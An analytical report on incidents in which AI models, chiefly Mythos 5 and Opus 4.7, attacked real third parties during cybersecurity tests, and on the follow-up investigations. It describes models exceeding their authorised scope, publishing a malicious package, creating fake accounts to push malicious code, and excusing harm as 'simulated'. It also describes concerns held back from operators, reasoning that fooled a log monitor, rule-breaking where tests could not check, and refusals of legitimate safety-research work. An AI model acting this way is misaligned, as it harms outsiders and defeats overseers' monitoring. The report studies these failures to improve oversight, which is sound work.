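The operators were also wrong about the internet connection, and the models got the error from the prompt. Anthropic admits that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Other faults in the exercises made an attack on outsiders more likely. Irregular picked a fictional company name that matched a real website's, the command for quitting didn't work, and one target shut down too early. In every incident except the one with Mythos 5, the model turned to outside systems only after failing with its assigned target.

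These four incidents would not have happened if the connection had been closed, but the attacks also required the models' errors. Similarly, it seems the robotaxi would not have dragged the pedestrian without both a misjudged collision and a faulty map. Models can also reach outsiders when they are given internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a UK AI Security Institute test that gave it such access.

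### How the incidents came to light

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and had then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The Claude models had an open path to the internet, so they did not have to break out of isolation.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. It began the review on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found the six runs behind the first three incidents. That is about one in 23,500 of the runs reviewed, but the rate among runs with an open connection may have been higher, because many of the runs may not have had one.

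The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months. It took a day to find once someone looked. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic, objecting that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have detected the incidents. The letter dated the earliest incident to April because Anthropic had not yet disclosed the January attack.

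The first search missed the January attack because Anthropic, to publish quickly, had relied on AI agents for the search, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, including that one. The attack went unnoticed for about seven months, until staff discovered the gap in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic next searched about 481 million records, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding them again is some evidence that the search works, but Anthropic had learned what to look for from those same incidents, so it is weaker evidence that the search would catch a different kind of attack.

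Most of what the public knows about the incidents still comes from Anthropic, which has published a transcript of only the Mythos 5 run. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and records. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's 5 November 2026 report on AI's contribution to Anthropic's research is separate from that investigation.

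### The July explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had false information about where they were, and they did what would have been acceptable if that information had been true. By Shah and colleagues' definitions, the attacks would be mistakes rather than misalignment.

This view had reasonable support. The models' task was to attack a system, and their operators had told them that everything around them was simulated. Designers of such exercises routinely add realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. The models stuck to the task and used basic techniques, and none of them deliberately tried to escape. The research model, the newest of the three that Anthropic knew about, stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic thought this might mean that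 more advanced models respond better, but cautioned that three uncontrolled incidents couldn't establish that.

The explanation works best for the beginning of a run. Suppose a model trusts its prompt enough to think there is only a 1% chance that it is on the real internet. If it then sees ten independent clues, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds that the internet is real rise from 1:99 to about 10:1. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions after it got online, so it had many chances to see such clues. The strength of those clues depends on how realistic a simulation can be. A sign-up page is easy to copy, but it is much harder to fake an internet full of working websites and security companies that inspect new software as it appears.

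The explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 well, because the false statement about internet access can't excuse an attack on a company that the model knew was real. The model also had to assume that the company had agreed to take part, which nobody had told it. Anthropic's July report acknowledged that Opus 4.7 kept going, and that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour regardless of what it believed. The January incident later weakened the idea that newer models respond better, because the oldest of the four models had tried to quit as soon as its task became impossible.

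The July report also relied on the models' written reasoning to establish what they believed. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Based on further experiments, it now attributed the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness.

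## Was the false belief sincere?

For the 9 September assessment, Anthropic's researchers tested the models' stated beliefs by changing the evidence the models saw and checking whether their behaviour changed too. Anthropic had blamed "motivated reasoning" in a post on 31 August. In September it settled on "biased reasoning", which is a slightly weaker claim because an agent can read evidence in a biased way without knowing it.

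### Four ways to find out what a model believed

Anthropic mainly read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Models don't write down everything that influences them, so a model may have had doubts that don't appear in the text.

The researchers also asked follow-up questions by cutting off a recorded run, inserting a question from a human, such as whether the target was real, and collecting the model's answers. The wording affected the answers, and "What's going on?" often got a different reply than a pointed question about the real internet did.

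Resampling means re-running a model from a chosen point in the record, usually after editing the record. It can test whether adding a clue that the target is real makes the model attack less often. In longer replays, another Claude model made up the responses of the computers under attack, and these may not have been realistic. The replayed model's input also includes its earlier actions, so it may continue an attack mainly because the record already contains one.

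Finally, the researchers examined the models' activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in a paragraph, but the description can include false details. The template lens measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word, so it produces only single words.

The chain of thought and the follow-up answers are informative only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly. Anthropic still says it trusts them most, because researchers have more experience with them. That preference is odd, given that the investigation began because the company had relied too heavily on what models wrote. Resampling seems the best guide to sincerity, because it tests whether the supposed belief affects what the model does.

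Claude models also graded most of the results, and Anthropic couldn't check them all by hand. Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both conditions similarly.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during its run, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies said 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as real in its chain of thought. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

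This comparison is weaker evidence against the model's sincerity than it looks, because the copies had to answer the question and, having seen none of the earlier context, had no reason to expect a simulation. Suppose an output is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. A copy that starts at a 50% chance that the output is real will correctly raise that to 67% and call it real, while a model that starts at 1% will correctly raise it to 2% and call it simulated.

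But Mythos 5 became more sure that it was in a simulation as such outputs accumulated, when an honest reasoner should have become less sure. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after the model committed to publishing its malicious package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package.

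Mythos 5 may therefore have talked itself out of the doubts it had when it made the plan, and been sincere by the time it published the package. The software around the model twice condensed its history into a summary. Acknowledgements fell to almost nothing after the first summary and rose to about 40% after the second. The outside world hadn't changed at those moments, so what the model said about it must have depended heavily on its own notes.

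Mythos 5's acknowledgements of harm also rose from 13% to 27% when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't see. This suggests that the model held back some concerns when it expected humans to read its answers, though most of its private answers didn't acknowledge harm either. It was less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%), but that difference is too small to mean much.

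When the model admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% at most. In the earlier server example, even a 2% chance would be too high to justify carrying on.

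The model's defence was that its next step, registering a throwaway account, was not itself harmful, and that it would stop if it met identity checks that looked genuine. In the actual run, it did not stop when asked for an email address and a phone number.

Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. But some of its answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest reports of what it believed.

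### What it took to stop Mythos 5

Anthropic replayed the run from action 58, when the model was exploring the network, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers edited the preceding output to make the surroundings look more real or more fake, for example by changing details of a security certificate.

At action 67, when replays included signs that the target was real, the share in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, about 45% of the time. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of replays, with no clear difference between real and fake evidence. In one replay, it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless" of whether it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation.

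A model that didn't care about harm would behave like this. But when the model said that a target might be real, it may have raised its estimate of that chance only from 1% to 5%. When the researchers asked at the end of these replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17% of replays with signs of reality and 10% without, a difference that could be chance. The edits seem to have changed what the model mentioned more than what it concluded, so they are weaker evidence of indifference than the jump to 88% suggests.

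The researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, not emulated or a replica. In these replays, Mythos 5 never uploaded its package by the original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload it. If the model had been completely indifferent to real victims, the added line should not have changed its behavior.

Mythos 5 stopped when it was certain that the target was real, but not when it thought the target might be real. This resembles what criminal law often calls "recklessness", which means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. In the original run, the model never systematically tested whether the internet was real. In five places it noted that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real, although none of those steps was itself harmful.

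### Momentum

In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a user message limiting the scope to the systems named in the task. Without the message, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the message was the last thing it had read, it stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one of its own turns followed the message, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model.

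The message was an order about scope, so the experiment measures obedience, not belief. The turns after it presumably came from the original run, which had no such order. The replayed model would therefore have seen a record of itself apparently ignoring the order three times without consequence, which might suggest that the order didn't apply. That could explain part of the drop, though it is also a fair description of momentum, in which an agent treats its earlier steps as a reason for the next one.

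In a separate test between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Mythos 5 on a simulated network with deliberate internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). In the most detailed case, it mistakenly decided that a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, belonged to its target, and it submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer refused the code, the model created accounts in the names of invented people to vouch for it. The maintainer refused again, and the session ran out of time.

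AISI said in August that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the record from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

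Warnings worked much better before the attack than during it. Infobae reports that when Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn that real people could get hurt, the model began the attack in 13% of replays, down from 83%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when given explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic's explanation is that the model believed its strategy was already approved because of its own progress notes.

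AISI's own experiments are stronger evidence against an honest mistake. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, researchers told Mythos 5 plainly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and it attacked no less often. The model sometimes said that an attack would do harm and then carried it out. In the package incident, by contrast, a single plain statement had stopped the upload.

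Timing could explain the difference. The package statement came before Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, while many of the GitHub warnings came after the attack had begun. The situations also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, operators should not count on persuading an agent to stop an attack once it has started, and would need to cut off its access.

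### Signs of doubt in the model's activations

When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the template lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often than in comparable text (11.6% of positions versus 8.2%). The autoencoder gave similar hints. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's description included the idea that the environment was real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout run by the payment company Stripe, while the autoencoder described a real Stripe page.

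Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence of hidden doubts, which seems right. The Stripe page was real, and the model's activations have to represent what is on the page before the model can interpret it. The tool may have detected the features of a genuine page rather than a belief that the page was genuine.

The autoencoder also described some of the model's follow-up answers as attempts to justify continuing. These descriptions appeared consistently in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. But the model was openly arguing in those answers that it could continue, so the autoencoder may only have summarised the text.

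### The research model's lucky stop

The unreleased research model did investigate whether the internet was real, but it wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica. Anthropic later showed a fresh copy of the model the evidence from that investigation, one piece at a time, and the copy classified 66% of the pieces as pointing to the real internet. The original had classified 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and had taken no position on the rest. The gap between copy and original is much smaller than for Mythos 5, partly because this comparison covers only the period when the model was actively considering the question.

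When Anthropic replayed the investigation, the model concluded that the internet was simulated in 75% of the replays, so the original mistake was not a fluke. When the researchers gave it only unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, it recognized this and never attacked them. But it then always looked for other targets that might be simulated. A model that keeps searching until it finds a target that seems permissible will eventually make a mistake that lets it continue.

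In July, Anthropic had described it as a hopeful sign that this model decided to stop after recognising a real company's name. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when they replaced the real name with a fictitious one. It always backed off when they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated.

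So the model's beliefs about reality did affect its behaviour, but it rarely drew the right conclusion without help. If each stretch of ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within a hundred actions would be

$$1-0.945^{10}\approx 43\%$$

But the model may keep repeating the same reasoning, in which case a replay that gets past the first ten actions might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

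Letting the model quit had a much larger effect. In one set of replays, the instructions said that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When it was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The model had apparently attacked outsiders largely because it was trying to finish an impossible task that it couldn't quit. A working quit command is also one of the easiest precautions an operator can take.

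The researchers told the model that it had accepted evidence of a simulation too easily and asked whether this was biased. It conceded at least part of the point every time, and in 28% of its answers it went on to conclude that the environment was real. These concessions are weak evidence because the researchers had supplied the criticism in their question. The model's answers were more revealing when the researchers asked whether it would go on if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it then continued with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

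### Opus 4.7 and the missing permission

Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company, and, as expected, further evidence of this made almost no difference to its behavior. The model acted against the real website in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% after Anthropic added a domain registration record showing that the company had existed for years.

When a banner on the company's system said that access was not permitted, the figure fell to about 23%. Nearly all of the remaining actions only read pages or data, and 2% of replays included attempts to change data, bypass a login or scan the system. A firm note from the operator prohibiting access stopped the model completely. These results suggest that Opus 4.7 did believe it had permission and that permission mattered to its decisions.

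The model had little reason to think so, however. When asked follow-up questions, it said 75% of the time that it was authorised. But when asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. This second question strongly hinted at the right answer, but the model could have asked itself the same thing at any point. It raised ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

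Anthropic also asked the model how likely it considered three possibilities. On average, it gave a 27% chance that the system was built for the exercise, 47% that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to them. If these numbers reflect what the model believed during the attack, it accepted a one-in-four chance of harming an outsider. It may instead have worked out the numbers only when asked, in which case it attacked a company without considering the most obvious risk.

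Anthropic's July account contained similar evidence. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), in two of the four runs the model concluded that the organisers had included the real company on purpose. In the other two, it apparently went ahead without even this justification.

The early Opus 4.6 gave the most consistent answers. It always said it was authorised and never said its targets were most likely unrelated outsiders. Anthropic has not run replays of that incident, so there is little to test those answers against.

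### Honest error, rationalisation, momentum or indifference?

Several explanations could be true of the same run, but each of them has trouble with some of the results.

| Explanation | Results that support it | Results it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A plain statement stopped Mythos 5's upload, and a banner mostly stopped Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 grew more confident as the evidence against it accumulated |
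| Rationalisation | Mythos 5's doubts faded after it committed to a plan, and it admitted more in private | Anthropic found no clear sign that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was false |
| Momentum | Reminders and warnings worked much better before an attack or just before the next action | Why the models chose to attack in the first place |
| Indifference | AISI's warnings did not reduce the attacks, even when Mythos 5 admitted the harm | The research model gave up as soon as it had a permitted way to do so |

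Honest error fits Opus 4.7 best, though even then the model must have been quite careless. Its belief about permission affected what it did, and it stopped the attack when it learned that the belief was false. For Mythos 5, honest error explains at most the start of the run.

A mixture of rationalisation and momentum best fits the rest of that run. The model had a plan, interpreted new evidence in a way that protected it, and then relied on those interpretations. It could have done this without secretly believing that the internet was real. People who deceive themselves often sincerely hold the convenient belief by the end, and the near-zero acknowledgements at the time of publication are consistent with the model having done the same.

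If Mythos 5 had been purely indifferent to harm, it would be hard to explain why a single sentence stopped the upload. But it clearly gave too little weight to possible harm, which probably contributed to its bias. Anthropic could learn more by offering Mythos 5 the same permitted way out it offered the research model. If Mythos 5 took it, its attacks would seem to come more from a failure to abandon a task than from a lack of concern for victims.

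### Newer models in the same situation

To study more than a handful of runs, Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. An automated auditor created the simulated environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Across 150 runs, the researchers counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system.

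| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox in other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the security exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Those results look more like one unusually bad model than steady progress. The sandbox tests, which covered ordinary software and data work, show clearer improvement. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in all these tests, but its own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

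Every model that did severe harm in the security exercise had claimed in its reasoning that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people it dealt with as bots or actors.

These claims were correct, because the exercise was a simulation. A model that does harm only when it can tell that nothing is real may be harmless in real use, but the test can't distinguish it from a model that would use the same excuse anywhere. The auditor's messages sometimes read as if a language model had written them, which could have revealed the simulation.

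Anthropic also replayed the original incidents with newer models taking over partway through. When the replay started just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to continue every time, Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 itself declined about 23% of the time. But Opus 5 almost always continued when it took over from the research model. These replays lasted one turn and asked a model to continue another model's work, so they are weak evidence of what it would do over a long run of its own.

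### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. It looked mainly at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 2% to 4% of training episodes for the models examined. Most often, a model broke a rule because the tests wouldn't check it. In about one in 4,000 episodes, Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act by saying that the environment was simulated. In one episode, it had no credit card to buy a ticket, so it used a colleague's and reasoned that this was fine in a sandbox. Many of these tasks were faulty and had no legitimate solution.

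Neither pattern became more common as training went on, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged them directly. But the training environments really were simulated, and a model trained in simulations has good reason to expect another one, just as a model with old training data has reason to expect an earlier date. Mythos 5 could have sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Going from "this is simulated" to "so anything is allowed" is dangerous because the first belief will sometimes be wrong.

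Anthropic also scored models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. But Mythos 5 did severe harm nearly four times as often as Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the security exercise, so biased reasoning as measured here can't fully explain why it behaved so badly. Its greater willingness to take risks for a task may matter more.

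One decision in training probably made things worse. Anthropic had a few tasks designed to teach models to respect boundaries. In each task, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around it. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with such tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic worried that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

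That version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, so the boundary tasks were not the only difference. A later experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a point midway through, where the average bias score was about 5.2, and used a wider range of boundary tasks. The resulting model scored about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

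For this comparison, Anthropic reports only the bias score, not how often each model did harm. A model that merely stopped writing down its excuses would also get a better score. That explanation seems less likely here because the tasks reward a model for actually giving up, but the two versions should also go through the security exercise.

### When the excuse convinces the monitor

An agent's false belief can mislead the systems that supervise it. Anthropic ran the record of the package attack through a monitor that reviews logs afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%. Punto Informatico reports a similar warning from AISI that biased reasoning can make harmful actions look harmless to anyone monitoring a model's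 thoughts.

Running the same monitor twice, once with the chain of thought and once without, would have caught both attacks. Always removing the chain of thought would have missed the research model's attack, which the monitor caught only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

A different safeguard, the classifier that checks each action in Claude Code's automatic mode, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can stop a run in progress, reliably catch all of these behaviours. It built them after the incidents, so they have not yet been shown to catch an unfamiliar attack.

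### Anthropic as judge of its own models

The September findings are more credible because they contradict an explanation that suited Anthropic better. The company was slower to give up that explanation elsewhere. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists criticisms from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who points to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

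Jake Moore of the security company ESET also blamed the set-up. He told ITPro, in *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, that this was a clear design fault because models reach the outside world only if humans give them the means. That is a good argument for better isolation, but AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as many ordinary users of agents do, and the model still should not have attacked a stranger's project.

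The more reassuring parts of the September assessment have less evidence. Anthropic says these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But in its own sandbox tests, which covered ordinary coding work, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs. Anthropic also says current training methods can probably fix these failures, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did severe harm in nearly a third of the simulated exercises.

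METR's investigation could test these claims. Anthropic has agreed to let METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). The first agreement was for eight weeks, so it would have ended around early November. METR does not appear to have published any findings by then.

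METR did publish a lighter review of another Anthropic document on 20 October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, so it is not an independent account of the attacks. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

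Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read the model's reasoning and dispute the interpretation. Repeating the replays requires access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected partners, and examining activations requires access to the model's internals. The chain of thought is therefore the easiest evidence for outsiders to check, but it is also the evidence that misled Anthropic in July.

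## How well models tell a test from real use

Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, while the models in Anthropic's later exercises correctly called a simulation fake. A model that mistakes real use for a test may drop the caution it would show if it thought people could get hurt. Mistaking a test for real use usually does little harm, and it lets testers see how the model would behave with real users.

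Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, stated or not, that someone is testing it. This belief makes test results harder to interpret, because the model may behave well only because it expects someone to check, or badly because it believes nobody can get hurt.

### Hits and false alarms

A hit is a test that the model calls a test, and a false alarm is a real session that it calls a test. Write $H$ for the share of tests it recognises and $F$ for the share of real sessions it wrongly suspects. Then

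$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{false alarms}}=\frac{\text{number of tests}}{\text{number of real sessions}}\times\frac{H}{F}$$

so the value of a model's suspicion depends on how common tests are, as well as on how good the model is at spotting them.

Suppose a model has learned to suspect a test whenever it sees placeholder data, such as a customer named John Doe. Such data appear in 60% of tests and 5% of real sessions. In training, 95% of the model's sessions are tests, so in 10,000 sessions it would suspect a test 5,725 times and be right 5,700 times. After release, only 1% of its sessions are tests, so in 10,000 sessions it would suspect a test 555 times and be right 60 times.

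| | Tests | Real sessions | Hits | False alarms | Suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 9,500 | 500 | 5,700 | 25 | 99.6% |
| After release | 100 | 9,900 | 60 | 495 | 10.8% |

The model's rule is almost always right in training, but the same rule is wrong about nine times in ten after release. A model that also kept assuming tests were as common as in training would do even worse. It would suspect every session of being a test, because 89% of the training sessions without placeholder data were tests too.

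*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites a false alarm rate from real use. OpenAI reported that its models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Even at this low rate, if one session in 1,000 were a test and the model caught every one, 10,000 sessions would produce 10 correct detections and about 76 false alarms.

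### Simulated and real coding sessions

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The leading models of the time did much better than chance, though not as well as people. But when tests and real sessions involve different tasks, a model can tell them apart by noticing an odd request, even if the simulated surroundings are convincing.

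In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the task from the effect of its surroundings. They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the users and makes up the computer's responses while another model is tested. They found Petri's sessions often unrealistic, so they built a version that imitates Claude Code as Anthropic's staff might use it. They then summarised the tasks in records of AISI's real work with Claude Code and ran the same tasks in the simulation. Because the tasks matched, any remaining difference between the real and simulated sessions had to come from the surroundings.

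The researchers either showed a model one real and one simulated session and asked which was more likely to be a test, or loaded a single session into the model's context and asked whether it was a test. They put these questions to Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, but not to GPT-5, which they used in other parts of the study.

In the paired comparison, Opus 4.5 did best of the three models, correctly picking the simulated session as the test 62% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and most of the models scored below that, so they picked the real session more often than the simulated one. (This score measures much the same thing as the AUROC does for predictions of success.) When the models judged single sessions, they called simulated and real ones tests at similar rates, so $H$ and $F$ were nearly equal and their answers gave almost no information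 about which sessions were tests.

The real sessions all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions that it had produced itself. Opus could therefore have used differences in writing style as a clue, so its poor performance is stronger evidence that the simulation was realistic.

The result holds only for ordinary coding tasks. Souly and colleagues built the simulation to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and all three models could reliably tell those scenarios from real work. The models often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive or had high stakes. Making the simulated computer more realistic wouldn't help, because the request itself reveals the test. But if people made the same requests in real use, the models would presumably treat them with the same suspicion, and the test would still show how they behave there.

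No model sabotaged the research, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with it. There is some evidence that this wasn't just a reaction to the test. Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help AISI's researchers with their actual work, once when the job was only to format text describing the scenarios.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers a later round with 297 scenarios and four newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Again, no model started to sabotage anything, and every model could reliably tell the scenarios from real work when asked. The near-chance result came from matched ordinary tasks and this one came from sabotage scenarios, so the two results don't show that models improved from guessing to near certainty.

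### Suspicions that models don't voice

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about tests while working. Souly and colleagues also counted how often models said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 26.5% without it. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%.

These counts can overstate or understate how often models believe they're being tested. Models often mentioned a possible test and then treated the situation as real. A model can also suspect a test without writing that down, or write it where researchers can't see it. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI had no access to its reasoning.

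Järviniemi and colleagues ran Mythos 5 through a set of simulated security exercises. The model brought up the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers named an alignment test as at least part of the purpose. Some of those answers probably came from considering the question for the first time, so 45% likely overstates how often the model suspected a test during the exercise.

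Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview appeared to show even more evaluation awareness than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

### Models that disbelieve the date

A model that is wrong about the date can mistake real use for a test. It may believe the date is earlier than even its training cutoff. People keep writing about a month long after it ends, so the training data contain relatively little about the last months before the cutoff.

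In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to Google's Gemini 3, described how the model denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it news stories and other evidence, it accused him of faking them. He had forgotten to turn on its web search. After he turned it on, Gemini looked up the date, accepted it and apologised.

This is only an anecdote. Gemini's first reaction had some basis, since a user can easily type a false date or paste in a fake article, and the model had no way to check. But it was wrong to treat a date as suspicious at all just because it was later than its training data.

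Mythos 5 kept making the same mistake even with the whole internet available. Järviniemi and colleagues repeatedly asked it whether a real software developer was a simulated part of an exercise. In 12% of answers, it made an argument based on the date, which they classed as invalid. In about 1%, it argued that GitHub and other sources all gave the year as 2026, and that such consistency was a mark of a good simulation. The researchers reply that a lack of inconsistencies is evidence against a simulation, since sources on the real internet always agree about the year and simulated ones may not.

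Telling a model today's date would not be enough to correct this, since Mythos 5 saw the date and took it as a sign of fakery. An operator could also tell the model when its training data end and that it should expect to be in use after that.

### A real website and supposedly fake people

The GitHub attack that UK AISI discovered on 28 July 2026 targeted the developer. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had been comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in AISI's security tests at the time but no longer is.

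AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long attack, so they don't represent 19 separate decisions to break the rules. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and account details on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

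Faulty instructions explain part of this. In some runs, the prompt wrongly ruled out the network that the intended solution required, so the task looked impossible within its limits. But agents also went beyond the limits when the instructions were correct.

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the agent behind the most serious attack first rejected one approach because real-world harm was "completely off the table", then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as thinking it more likely that the year really was 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". It still treated the developers it was targeting as part of the exercise. Later it wrote that because this was the real GitHub, "the consequences are genuine", and continued the attack.

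An agent can believe that a website is real but a person on it is not, since the designer of an exercise could open a GitHub account for an invented developer. This agent called its targets "personas", so it may have thought they were not real people. The useful question is whether it had any good evidence that this developer was invented.

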